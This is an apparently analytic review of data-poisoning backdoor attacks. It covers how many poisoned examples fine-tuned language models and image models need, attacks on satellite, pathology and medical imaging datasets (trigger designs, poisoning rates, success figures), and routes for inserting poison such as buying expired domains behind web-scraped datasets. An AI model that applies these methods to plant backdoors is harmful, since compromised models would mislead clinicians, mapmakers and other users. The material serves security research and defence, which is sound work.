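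They found a slight dependence on size in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. For one model, they fitted this formula to the results:

attack success = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

Here *n* is the number of fine-tuning examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 20 when *n* is 100,000. The number required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same results and that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

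The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of data. In a test on GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In a separate test at a fixed learning rate, the model needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples whether it trained on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on enough clean examples afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

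All of this evidence comes from text models. A trigger phrase is identical each time a model processes it, whereas cropping and resizing can alter an image patch or remove it. Carlini and Terzis's models also trained on every image 30 times, while the fine-tuned language models trained on each example once, so the same number of poisoned examples does not mean the same amount of training on them. The text results make it plausible that the number of poisoned images needed is also nearly constant across dataset sizes, but that number cannot be estimated from them.

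### A claim about medical images

In their review *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) state that an image network requires about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether it is trained on 10,000 images or 1 million. They also describe a hypothetical case in which 250 poisoned scans among a million make a radiology system miss lung cancers.

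The source cited for the claim is the 2019 journal version of BadNets, which does not support it. Gu and colleagues used no medical images, and their digit and traffic-sign datasets had far fewer than a million images. In the digit experiments, they varied the poisoning rate but not the dataset size, and even the lowest rate they compared meant poisoning far more than 400 images. Their attacker also controlled the training, while the insider in the review can only contribute data.

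The review's summary table gives the same range, 200 to 400, for vision transformers and cites a 2018 paper, but researchers only began using vision transformers for image classification about two years later.

Abtahi and colleagues attribute the supposed constancy to repetition. They write that 250 poisoned images give a model 750 to 1,250 exposures over three to five passes through the data, which is enough however much clean data there is. But the number of exposures alone clearly does not decide the outcome, as results from the benchmark their review cites at this point, by Schwarzschild and colleagues, show. In the standardised CIFAR-10 test where the clean-label attack succeeded only 1% of the time, the networks saw each of the 500 poisoned images 200 times, for 100,000 exposures in all. In another test, with 250 poisoned images among the 100,000 in Tiny-ImageNet, neither of the backdoor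 attacks tested ever succeeded. Those attacks made only faint changes to the images and kept the labels correct, so a cruder attack might have worked.

The claim may be roughly right for some attacks. Carlini and Terzis's dataset-size test would have been a much better reference for it, but the review cites their paper for a different point. In that test, 300 poisoned images had the same effect in datasets ranging from 50,000 to 3 million images. The test used web images and captions, though, so it would not justify a figure for scans or slides.

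### The same 300 images in a small archive

The next table shows what happens when 300 poisoned images go into datasets of different sizes. The middle row is a dataset the size of EuroSAT, and the last is a small archive of 2,100 images. The third column compares the 300 images with the number in one class, assuming ten classes of equal size.

| Training images | 300 images as a share of the dataset | 300 images compared with one class | 0.01% of the dataset | 1% of the dataset |
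|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 300 images | 30,000 images |
| 27,000 | 1.1% | 11% | about 3 images | 270 images |
| 2,100 | 14% | 143% | less than 1 image | 21 images |

If 300 images were the minimum for every dataset, an attacker would have to poison 0.01% of a web dataset but 14% of a small archive. Comparing these percentages would make the archive seem about 1,400 times harder to backdoor, although both attacks need the same 300 images. Applying the 0.01% figure to the archive would underestimate the minimum as a fifth of an image.

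The percentage still matters, because a small archive can make poison harder to insert or hide even if it does not raise the number of images needed. A curator who looked through the small archive would find that one picture in seven was poisoned, and few contributors could supply that many without attracting attention. A clean-label attack with 300 images would be impossible, because no class has that many.

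However, nobody has shown that the number stays constant for datasets this small. Carlini and Terzis's smallest dataset had 50,000 images, nearly twice as many as EuroSAT and 24 times as many as the small archive. They also trained an image–caption model from scratch at every size, whereas the owner of 2,100 labelled images would more likely fine-tune a pretrained network. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning made one trigger much easier to plant and another much harder.

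The theory is also inconclusive. Manoj and Blum's formula gives no minimum. In Peinemann and colleagues' proof, the single poisoned sample generally has to become more extreme as the dataset grows, which suggests that a small archive could be easier to backdoor than a large one.

The number of poisoned images needed in a small archive could be well below 300. Zeng and colleagues' specially designed trigger worked with three poisoned images in a set of 12,454 faces. The number could also be higher if the archive has many classes with few images in each and the attacker uses a plain patch. A direct test would cut one archive down to several sizes, keep the trigger, network and class balance the same, and lower the number of poisoned images at each size until the backdoor failed. It would also have to account for the number of training steps, because a smaller dataset gives the network fewer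 steps in the same number of passes.

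## Experiments on satellite and aerial images

UC Merced is a collection of 2,100 aerial photographs from the US Geological Survey, the same number of images as the small archive in the last example. It has 100 images in each of 21 classes, such as forest, golf course and storage tanks. Researchers have planted backdoors in models trained on it and on several larger archives. The land-cover experiments whose poisoning rate is known used 10% or 30%, whereas many attacks on ordinary photographs worked below 1%. The researchers mostly chose these rates in advance and did not search for the lowest one that worked, so the higher rates don't show that satellite archives are harder to backdoor.

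### White squares and white roofs

*Deep Learning from Space* (Brewer, 2022) tested a visible trigger on UC Merced and on a set of overhead road images from Virginia, sorted into high, middle and low road quality. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, calls this the first study of backdoors in satellite image classification. The attacker placed a white square of 25 by 25 pixels, about 1% of the area of a UC Merced image, in the top left corner and changed the label. A standard network, VGG-16, then trained on these images and the clean ones.

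Brewer found that attack success ranged from 0 to 100%, depending strongly on which classes the attacker chose and on features common in satellite images. The study's abstract gives no poisoning rate for this range, so the result is evidence that the classes matter but is little help in estimating how many images an attacker needs.

The dissertation analyses both the similarity between classes and the similarity of images to the trigger, and either could plausibly matter. From above, a flat roof, a lorry or a storage tank can look much like a white square. Suppose the attacker wants car parks with the square to be classified as forest. Clean photographs of car parks often contain white vans, and from their correct labels the network learns that a white rectangle does not mean "forest". The fixed size and position of the attacker's square make it easier to distinguish, but the clean images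 still make the backdoor harder to learn. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, such a trigger points in a direction where clean data vary a lot. Clean images of open water would interfere much less with the same trigger.

Similarity between classes could help the attacker. UC Merced has separate classes for dense, medium-density and sparse housing, so a weak trigger may be enough to make a model confuse one with another, while making it label a beach as a tennis court takes a stronger trigger. An unpoisoned model also confuses similar classes more often, which raises the attack's apparent success rate.

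Unequal class sizes may add to the effect on the road images. Of the 53,686 images in the full set, 47,557 show high-quality roads and only 712 show low-quality ones. If an attacker relabelled 100 images of better roads as "low", those images would make up 0.2% of the dataset but 12% of the images with that label. The same number relabelled as "high" would make up 0.2% of that class.

### A faint trigger at a rate of 30%

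Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, designed a trigger that is harder to see. The method works as follows:

1. The attacker averages one image from each of ten classes to make a trigger image.
2. A mathematical tool called a wavelet transform splits this image, and each image to be poisoned, into a coarse part (broad areas of light and colour) and a detailed part (edges and textures).
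3. The attacker replaces 40% of the poisoned image's coarse part with that of the trigger image and leaves its details alone.

The roads and roofs stay sharp, and only the overall colouring shifts slightly. In a second version, the trigger image consists of strips cut from the ten images, which leaves faint but visible horizontal bands.

The attacker also changes the label of each poisoned image to the next class in the list. Dräger and colleagues used half of UC Merced for training, so a poisoning rate of 30% meant 315 poisoned images, or about 15 per class. They also trained on half of AID, a collection of 10,000 Google Earth images that specialists labelled in 30 classes. There, 30% meant 1,500 poisoned images, or about 50 per class. For comparison, they tested three older triggers at the same rate, including Brewer's white square.

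The table gives their results for ResNet-18. "Wrong answers" is the share of triggered test images that the model assigned to any wrong class.

| Trigger | UC Merced: wrong answers | UC Merced: clean accuracy | AID: wrong answers | AID: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | 96% | – | 95% |
| White square | 45% | 84% | 94% | 93% |
| Diagonal pattern | 42% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Slight warping | 21% | 83% | 24% | 77% |
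| Faint average of ten images | 73% | 92% | 96% | 92% |
| Faint strips of ten images | 89% | 94% | 98% | 94% |

Dräger and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of triggered images that the model misclassifies. This is a looser measure than the one used elsewhere in these comparisons, because the model does not have to give the attacker's chosen label. On AID, for example, the warping trigger had a success rate of 24%, but the same model also misclassified 23% of clean images, so the trigger had almost no effect. The faint triggers clearly had a much larger effect, but the paper's tables do not show how often an unpoisoned model misclassifies images with the trigger, so some of the wrong answers may come from the altered colours alone.

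The two archives had the same poisoning rate, yet the white square was about twice as effective on AID. AID's larger poison count may explain this, given the evidence that counts matter more than rates. But the AID model also received more training. Both models made 15 passes through their data in batches of 64 images, which updated the weights about 250 times for UC Merced and nearly 1,200 times for AID. The choice of network also mattered. On AlexNet, the white square reached 86% on UC Merced. Across the 16 networks that Dräger and colleagues tested with the faint average, 67% to 93% of answers were wrong on UC Merced and 93% to 98.5% on AID.

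Shifting every class to the next one is also harder than sending all triggered images to a single class, as Zhu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 showed. An attacker who wanted every triggered scene classified as forest might therefore need to poison far fewer than 315 images, even on UC Merced.

Such a high rate would be hard to hide from anyone who checked the labels. If 30% of the images were mislabelled, a reviewer who looked at ten at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one wrong label. On UC Merced, the white square also lowered the model's clean accuracy by 12 percentage points, which an owner who knew what accuracy to expect on this dataset would probably notice.

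Dräger and colleagues also tested other poisoning rates, varying the strength of the faint average at the same time. A higher rate generally produced more wrong answers on triggered images but lowered clean accuracy. With the trigger at 10% strength, clean accuracy on UC Merced fell from about 92% at a poisoning rate of 10% to about 63% at 40%. They chose 30% as a compromise between the two measures, not as a minimum.

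Trigger strength also mattered at a fixed poisoning rate. In tests that mixed the average image directly into the pixels of UC Merced photographs, without the wavelet step, the share of wrong answers rose from 21% at 10% strength to 71% at 40%, with 315 poisoned images each time. This agrees with the theoretical trade-off between the strength of a trigger and the number of samples that carry it.

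### Marks in bands that nobody looks at

An ordinary photograph has red, green and blue bands. The Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 bands, including these three, most of them at wavelengths people cannot see. A curator normally views only the red, green and blue bands, as a colour picture, and so would not see a trigger in the other ten.

Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, tested a backdoor attack on the 13-band version of EuroSAT. They put a small bright square in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images in each class and labelled those images "river". They assumed that the attacker trains the model for the victim, for example as an outside contractor, and so can change the training settings as well as the images and labels.

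When the square appeared in all 13 bands, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images for every square size from 2 by 2 to 10 by 10 pixels, in tiles of 64 by 64. Clean accuracy was 91% to 93% for a small network, compared with 93% without poisoning, and did not fall for a larger one.

The researchers then divided the bands into two groups, using a method that estimates which parts of the input a model relies on. Six bands were important for recognising rivers: the three visible ones, two at the edge of the infrared and one that detects thin cloud. The other seven were less important, and all lie outside visible light. A trigger in either group alone succeeded at least 99% of the time, with clean accuracy between 91% and 94%. A model can therefore learn a trigger that a curator would never see in the colour view.

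A label check would still catch the mislabelled tiles. The attack would be much more worrying for a curated collection if it also worked with correct labels, because a reviewer would then see a river labelled "river", with no visible mark on it. Islam and colleagues did not test the hidden trigger with correct labels. An owner who trains only on the three visible bands would also defeat the attack by accident, because the trigger is in the bands they discard.

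The extra bands might reduce the number of poisoned images an attacker needs. Thirteen bands give each tile 53,248 values instead of 12,288, and in theory an attacker benefits from finding a direction in which clean images barely vary. Three of the bands have an obvious one, because the satellite records them with pixels 60 metres wide, six times as wide as in the sharpest bands, but EuroSAT stores every band at 64 by 64 pixels. Each original pixel in those three bands therefore covers about 6 by 6 stored pixels, and a 2 by 2 trigger would be finer than anything the sensor could have recorded. A network should learn such a trigger easily, but a program that looked for impossibly fine detail could also find it easily.

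The EuroSAT results cannot confirm this, because nearly every version of the attack reached a 100% success rate. If squares of every size always succeed in every group of bands, the poisoning rate is too high to show which version needs the fewest images.

The attacker also controlled a larger share of the target class than the 10% rate suggests. Up to 2,700 EuroSAT tiles were poisoned, depending on how many went into training. Each class has 2,000 to 3,000 tiles, so 50% to 60% of the tiles labelled "river" carried the trigger. Islam and colleagues repeated the all-band attack on three larger archives, each with 324,000 to 400,000 training images, and again reached 100% success. At a 10% rate, each archive would contain more than 32,000 poisoned images.

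Islam and colleagues' attacker controlled training, but may not have needed to. The attack on all bands used ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, so someone who could only insert mislabelled images might do just as well. Islam and colleagues caution that getting a poisoned dataset to its victims is a serious obstacle in practice.

### Rates that nobody tried to lower

Some of the high poisoning rates in this literature are carried over from earlier work. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) uses 5%, 10% and 20% for three older attacks because those were their original settings. Lowering the rate for its own attack from 5% to 2% on CIFAR-10 reduced the success rate only from 100% to 99%. According to the paper, two rates are not enough to establish a minimum.

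Researchers who look for lower poisoning rates that still work often find them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) used the lowest rate that gave each attack about 90% success. It reports that earlier work on defences used much higher rates, which made the attacks easier to detect.

*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) offers the closest comparison with Dräger and colleagues' trigger. Its attack also hides the trigger in the frequencies of an image (its coarse and fine patterns) instead of drawing a visible mark. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with 50 poisoned images, 72% with 100, 85% with 200 and 99% with 500. It needed more poisoned images on VGG-19, where it failed with 200 and reached 99% with 500.

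If 200 to 500 images were also enough for EuroSAT, the poisoning rate would be about 1% to 2%, not 10%. For UC Merced, the same counts would be 19% to 48% of the 1,050 training images, so a rate of 30% would no longer look excessive. These counts come from CIFAR-10 and may not apply to satellite images, which are larger and fall into different classes, and many owners start from pretrained networks. A proper search for the minimum would keep Islam and colleagues' trigger and network and reduce the number of poisoned EuroSAT tiles step by step, from 2,700 to a few dozen. Their results give no reason to expect the attack to fail after the first few reductions.

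### Many tiles from few scenes

Dräger and colleagues also attacked segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, for example to map buildings and trees. The datasets for this task contain few scenes. Vaihingen, a set of aerial images of a German town, has 16 fully labelled scenes, of which 11 were used for training. Zurich Summer has 20 satellite scenes, of which 15 were used for training.

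The program cut these scenes into random crops of 256 by 256 pixels. It trained for 7,500 steps with 32 crops per step, or 240,000 crops in total. If it drew evenly from the 11 Vaihingen scenes, each scene supplied about 22,000 crops. If a poisoning rate of 30% refers to whole scenes, an attacker would need to tamper with only three or four files.

On Vaihingen, the faint average made the network PSPNet misclassify 85% of the pixels in triggered images. On clean images, its mean F1, a score that combines missed pixels and false alarms for each class, was 82.3 out of 100, barely below the 83.1 of an unpoisoned model. The white square led to errors on only 16% of pixels, which is probably little more than the model's ordinary error. A likely reason is that the network judges each pixel largely from its surroundings, and a square in one corner is far from most pixels, while a change of colouring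 reaches all of them. The best trigger for a curated archive may therefore depend on what its owner wants to produce from it.

These experiments did not compare poisoning crops from one scene with poisoning the same number of crops from many scenes. Crops from a single scene share light, season and buildings, so a network might link the attacker's label to that place instead of the trigger. If the crops came from several scenes, the trigger should be the only thing they have in common, but the attacker would have to tamper with more files.

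Satellites photograph the same place repeatedly, which could help attackers or curators. An attacker who laid a large white sheet on a field would add a trigger to every picture of that field until the sheet was removed, and the labels would stay correct. But the pictures would all show one location, so they might be less useful to the attacker than the same number from different places. Curators could compare pictures from different dates and look for a mark that appears in only one. Xu and colleagues list physical triggers as an open question and point out that light, shadow and distortion would affect them. They also describe earlier work on fooling models that are already trained, which identified viewing angle and changes over time as the main difficulties for marks in the real world.

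Labels from public maps, such as BigEarthNet's, are another untested factor. An out-of-date map can mislabel a tile without any attacker. A curator who often sees new housing estates labelled "farmland" may mistake a poisoned label for another map error. The backdoor experiments on UC Merced, AID and EuroSAT started from labels that people had assigned or checked, so they do not show whether such errors change the number of images an attacker must poison.

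### Object detection and radar

Many uses of aerial images depend on object detection, in which a model draws a box around each ship, vehicle or aircraft. *OOBA* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first backdoor designed for this task in remote sensing. The backdoor, planted by poisoning the training data, makes the detector put its boxes in the wrong place. The paper argues that methods made for ordinary photographs do not suit aerial images well. The nearest figure for the poisoning rate is 0.9%, from *CIS-BA*, which used ordinary video.

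Counting poisoned images may also be misleading here, because one aerial picture of a harbour can contain a hundred boats, each with its own bounding box. A single poisoned picture could therefore give the detector a hundred examples of the rule the attacker wants it to learn. A study of detection in a curated archive would need to report the number of altered objects as well as altered images.

Radar images also differ from photographs in containing speckle, a grainy pattern that changes from image to image. Under the theory of low-variation directions, a faint trigger that resembles speckle should need more poisoned images or a stronger mark, because clean images already vary in that way. A smooth trigger might avoid the problem. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) uses radar images of ships and military vehicles to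 test a defence against backdoors in federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their images. A malicious member controls its own part of the training and sends in changes to the model, so the share of malicious members cannot be converted into a number of poisoned images in an archive.

The land-cover experiments above also do not cover self-supervised pretraining. If an attacker had to poison half of a category, as Saha and colleagues did with ordinary photographs, the attack would require poisoning more than 100,000 tiles for BigEarthNet's "mixed forest" but only 164 for "burnt areas".

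## Experiments on microscopy and medical images

Researchers have tested backdoors on tissue slides far less often than on satellite images. A limited search of the preprint server arXiv found only two papers that test them on tissue, both using small stained tiles, and only one of these varied the poisoning rate. The search found no tests on PatchCamelyon (tiles of lymph nodes), PathMNIST and its family of small medical datasets, blood cells, or models that diagnose whole slides. It did not cover fluorescence images or medical journals, so other tests may exist.

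### Bowel tissue and a few labelled tiles

A hospital that adopts a large pretrained model often has few labelled images of its own. It can adapt a CLIP-type model by prompt learning, which replaces the opening words of each class description, such as "a histopathology image of", with a short series of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers on a small labelled set until the descriptions match the images, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

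Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, planted backdoors at this stage. In their scenario, a hospital sends some images to an outside company, which trains the prompt. The company controls the images, labels and training, and adjusts the trigger during training. The trigger combines a small patch in the bottom left corner with faint noise across the whole image, limited to 8 brightness steps out of 255.

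The paper's most detailed tests used PLIP, a pathology model, and 288 bowel-cancer tiles from NCT-CRC-HE-100K, 32 from each of the nine tissue classes. The table's counts are the published rates multiplied by 288, and its class poisoning rates are calculated on the assumption that the poisoned tiles come from other classes.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tiles | Class poisoning rate | Attack success |
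|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 9% | 59% |
| 2% | 6 | 16% | 72% |
| 3% | 9 | 22% | 95% |
| 4% | 12 | 27% | 98% |
| 5% | 14 | 30% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 29 | 48% | 99.9% |

The attack's success rate passes 90% somewhere between 6 and 9 poisoned tiles. Clean accuracy was 91% without poisoning and stayed at or above 90% at poisoning rates up to 15%. The tile counts are uncertain because the paper describes its 5% rate as 8 of the 288 tiles, which is 2.8%. If 8 is correct, the other counts should be a little over half as large.

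Hanif and colleagues also varied the number of tiles per class. If they kept their usual 5% poisoning rate, this is a small test of whether the number of poisoned tiles or the rate matters.

| Tiles per class | All tiles | Poisoned tiles at 5% | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1 or none | 1% |
| 4 | 36 | 2 | 54% |
| 8 | 72 | 4 | 61% |
| 12 | 108 | 5 | 94% |
| 16 | 144 | 7 | 89% |
| 32 | 288 | 14 | 99.9% |

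At a constant poisoning rate, success rose with the number of poisoned tiles. Four poisoned tiles among 72 worked about as well as three among 288, although the rate was five times higher with four. This fits the evidence from text and image–caption models that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the rate. However, five among 108 succeeded 94% of the time, and six among 288 only 72%. The paper gives no measure of spread for these figures, so chance may explain the gap. The larger sets also gave the attacker more images on which to adjust the trigger.

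Part of the success may come from the noise alone. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single faint noise pattern that disrupts several unpoisoned pathology models when added to input images. That pattern does not steer the models to a chosen class, but noise adjusted for one class might. Hanif and colleagues report no success rate for their trigger on a clean prompt.

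They also tested a plain BadNets-style patch, which is closer to what a contributor of mislabelled tiles could use. At the 5% rate, with the whole model fine-tuned, the patch succeeded 89% of the time on the bowel tiles with PLIP and 84% with QuiltNet, another pathology model. On two other tissue datasets, PanNuke and DigestPath, it succeeded 64% to 78% of the time. When only the prompt was trainable, success on the bowel tiles fell to 60% with PLIP and 15% with QuiltNet. A few mislabelled tiles can therefore be enough without a specially adjusted trigger, depending on how the owner adapts the model.

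*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original attack at a 5% poisoning rate, with an attacker who supplies a finished prompt. The success rate ranged from 82% to 98% across the two pathology models and three tissue datasets. With PLIP, heavy JPEG compression of the triggered bowel tiles cut the success rate from 98% to 56%, while clean accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points. A hospital that stores heavily compressed images might therefore weaken this attack unintentionally.

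The low counts apply to the adaptation set, not to the archive it comes from. Suppose an owner draws 32 tiles per class at random from the archive's 100,000. For an average of 9 of the 32 tiles in the target class to be poisoned, the attacker would have to poison 28% of that class in the archive, or more than 3,000 tiles if the nine classes were equally large. An attacker who can tamper with the adaptation set directly, like the company in the scenario, needs to poison only nine tiles.

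### X-rays, skin photographs and scans

The nearest other evidence comes from medical images that are not microscopy. None of these experiments searched below a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Images | Training images | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 diseases | at most 112,120 | 40% | at most about 44,800 | up to 100% |
| Skin photographs, 8 classes | about 16,900 | 10% | about 1,700 per pass | 99.5% |
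| Endoscopy video frames | about 1,400 | 20% | about 290 per pass | 17% of marked objects |
| Kidney CT | about 140 patients | 30% | not stated | 71% of tumour pixels |
| Chest X-rays with MedCLIP | not stated | 5% to 20% | no fixed number | 34% to 100% |

The first row comes from *Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021). The attacker adds the trigger and sets the labels but does not control the training, much like a dishonest contributor. One X-ray can show several diseases, so each image has 14 yes-or-no labels. The attacker sets the target disease to "yes" and all the others to "no".

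A single black pixel worked as a trigger. At the best point in training, the model gave the target disease a probability of at least 60% on every triggered X-ray from a patient without it. That threshold is lenient, since an unpoisoned model also met it on 57% of the X-rays. With a 90% threshold, the unpoisoned model's share fell to 27%, while the model with the one-pixel backdoor stayed at 100%. Triggers one or two pixels wide worked less consistently during training than those three or four pixels wide. The experiment poisoned 40% of the training images, so it is evidence that a trigger can be tiny, but not that a few poisoned images are enough.

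Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, produced the results for skin, endoscopy and CT. Their trigger uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). For the coarsest waves, the attacker mixes in the amplitudes of an unrelated photograph:

new amplitude = (1 − α) × amplitude in the medical image + α × amplitude in the photograph

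For the skin images, α was 0.15. The phases stay the same, so outlines remain in place and only the broad tones shift.

On skin photographs, a white patch, a blended picture and a slight warping also succeeded more than 99% of the time, so, as with EuroSAT, the success rates were too high to compare the triggers. The attacks worked less well on the other two tasks. On CT scans, where the attacker wanted the model to mark tumours as healthy kidney, the patch changed the labels of 59% of tumour pixels and warping only 22%. In endoscopy, where the model draws boxes around image faults and instruments, no trigger made it mistake more than 17% of the faults for instruments. Even hundreds of poisoned images may therefore achieve little when a model has to locate objects rather than classify whole images.

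The attacker in *FIBA* also controls the training. The poisoning rates are shares of each batch, and the program can put the trigger on different images in each pass. Over the 200 passes used for the skin images, the trigger might appear on far more than 1,700 different images. A contributor's poisoned images are the same in every pass, so the two attacks are not equivalent even at the same poisoning rate.

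MedCLIP, a CLIP-type model for chest X-rays, learns by matching each X-ray with any report text that has the same diagnosis, not just with the report written for that patient. One false label can therefore link an X-ray to many wrong texts. In *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned MedCLIP to test whether this makes mislabelling more effective.

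They started at a poisoning rate of 5% and raised it when the attack was too weak. A tone-shifting trigger like the one in *FIBA* worked 91% to 100% of the time at 5%. A patch chosen to blend into the X-ray needed a poisoning rate of 20% to work 98% of the time on a COVID-19 test. On a pneumonia test with two classes, the patch did no better than guessing at rates of 5% and 10%. The paper's abstract gives a rate of 0.05%, which does not match its list of settings. Each time the program loads an X-ray, it randomly determines whether to poison it, so there is no fixed set of poisoned images to count.

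Jin and colleagues point out that many medical images already contain marks that look like a patch trigger, and that medical labels are often wrong. These marks would make an attacker's patch less conspicuous, but they might also make the backdoor harder to learn, as white vans and roofs in aerial images might when the trigger is a white square.

None of these experiments varied the dataset size while keeping the attack the same, so they cannot test Abtahi and colleagues' claim that 200 to 400 poisoned images are enough for a dataset of any size.

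### What models learn from stain and scanner

Pathologists stain tissue to make its structure visible. Laboratories use different dyes, procedures and scanners, which leave a faint signature of the laboratory on every slide. The signature covers the whole slide, so it appears in every tile cut from that slide.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten pathology models respond to this signature. They took 2,000 tiles from 200 slides, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and ran them through each model to get its representations. A simple classifier trained on the representations from Phikon-v2, one of the ten models, then named the right centre for 99.3% of the tiles. It named the right cancer type for 83%.

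They also looked at the 50 tiles whose representations were most similar to each tile's, and calculated a robustness index:

index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

An index below 1 means the centre shapes the representations more than the cancer does. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

The signature also influenced mistakes. De Jong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method to classify tiles from the five centres as breast or bowel cancer, then examined the tiles it put in the wrong class. With Phikon-v2, the closest tile of the wrong class came from the same centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. As with a backdoor, something other than the tissue helps to decide the answer, but no attacker put it there.

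The study does not measure how many poisoned images a backdoor needs. The researchers did not alter any images or labels, or vary the share of tiles with a given signature. They also did not add one centre's signature to another centre's tiles to see whether the model's answers changed. Each centre supplied at least three of the five cancer types, so no signature corresponded to a single diagnosis. The results show that a model can detect a faint mark that covers the whole tile. A backdoor also requires the model to link that mark to one label strongly enough to override the evidence from the tissue.

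Curators expect slides to differ in colour, so they might overlook a stain-like tint used as a trigger. Under the theory of low-variation directions, though, such a trigger should need more poisoned tiles or a stronger tint in an archive with many contributors, where stain varies a lot, than in an archive from a single laboratory.

If an attacker used a tint as the trigger, ordinary slides from other laboratories might also activate the backdoor by accident, and the resulting errors could reveal the attack. In *FIBA*, the tones of other photographs activated the backdoor 83% of the time until Feng and colleagues trained the network to ignore them, which reduced the rate to 7%.

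### One contributed slide

The average slide in NCT-CRC-HE-100K supplies about 1,160 tiles. Suppose an archive has the same numbers of slides and tiles, but each slide has one of nine equally common diagnoses, which all its tiles inherit. An attacker contributes one more slide of average size, with a faint pattern across the whole scan and the target diagnosis as its label. The table compares this slide with three laboratory attacks described earlier.

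| Attack | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Class poisoning rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contributed slide | 1,160 | 1.1% | 9% | untested |
| Zhu and colleagues, false labels | 216 | 0.43% | 4% | 82% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, correct labels, selected images | 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 90% |
| Saha and colleagues, no labels | about 650 | 0.5% | 50% | 9% to 29% |

The slide supplies more poisoned images than any of the three. Its class poisoning rate is much lower than in Saha and colleagues' attack, but they suggested that a low rate might be enough in a larger unlabelled dataset, where each category has more images to poison. For the slide to work like the laboratory attacks, several conditions would have to hold:

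- **The curators use most of the slide.** De Jong and colleagues took only ten tiles from each one. With that limit, the attacker would have ten poisoned tiles instead of 1,160.
- **The slide enters training.** The curators may reserve it for testing or reject it.
- **The pattern survives preparation.** Programs may compress the scan, resize the tiles or adjust their colours to a common standard.
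- **The model learns from separate tiles.** Some pathology models combine the representations of all the tiles in a slide and learn from one diagnosis per slide. For them, the contributed slide is a single poisoned example.
- **The network links the diagnosis to the pattern.** The tiles also share a patient, a stain and a scanner, and any of these could explain the label equally well.

The last condition is the most doubtful. As with crops from a single satellite scene, the network could learn to recognise the slide instead of the pattern. The backdoor would then fail when the attacker added the pattern to a slide from another patient, even though the network had fitted all 1,160 training tiles. Those tiles may therefore be no more effective than a much smaller number of unrelated images.

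The slide's label also matters. If the diagnosis is false, one wrong entry mislabels every tile, but a pathologist who re-read the slide could correct them all. If the diagnosis is true, the attacker has to rely on a clean-label attack, which usually needs more images or careful selection. Slide-level labels might make this easier, because a slide diagnosed as cancer often contains healthy tissue too, and a healthy tile labelled "cancer" shows little visible evidence for its label. Such a tile could help the attacker in the same way as the hard-to-classify images that Nguyen and colleagues selected, and a reviewer would have no reason to change the slide's correct diagnosis.

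An experiment could separate these effects by poisoning the same number of tiles across one, ten or fifty slides and testing the trigger only on slides from other patients. It would also need a control model trained on the same slides without the trigger, because a slide's stain can influence a model's predictions.

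## How an attacker could get images into a collection

The experiments so far begin with the poisoned images already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could get them there. They measured how much an outsider could take over of each dataset they examined, without poisoning any of them. People were downloading these datasets at the time.

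### Buying old links

Publishers of many large web-scraped datasets distribute a list of web addresses with captions instead of the pictures themselves, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright. Each user then downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users get different pictures from the ones the curators saw.

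They looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as available only if every lookup failed and a registrar offered the name for sale. They ranked the available domains by cost per image, using prices from July 2023. An attacker could have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than 60 US dollars a year. The table converts their percentages into image counts.

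| Dataset | Images | 0.01% of the dataset | Images available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 74,700 | at least 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 40,800 | at least 204,000 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 330 | at least 2,600 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 100,000 | 10 | at least 610 |

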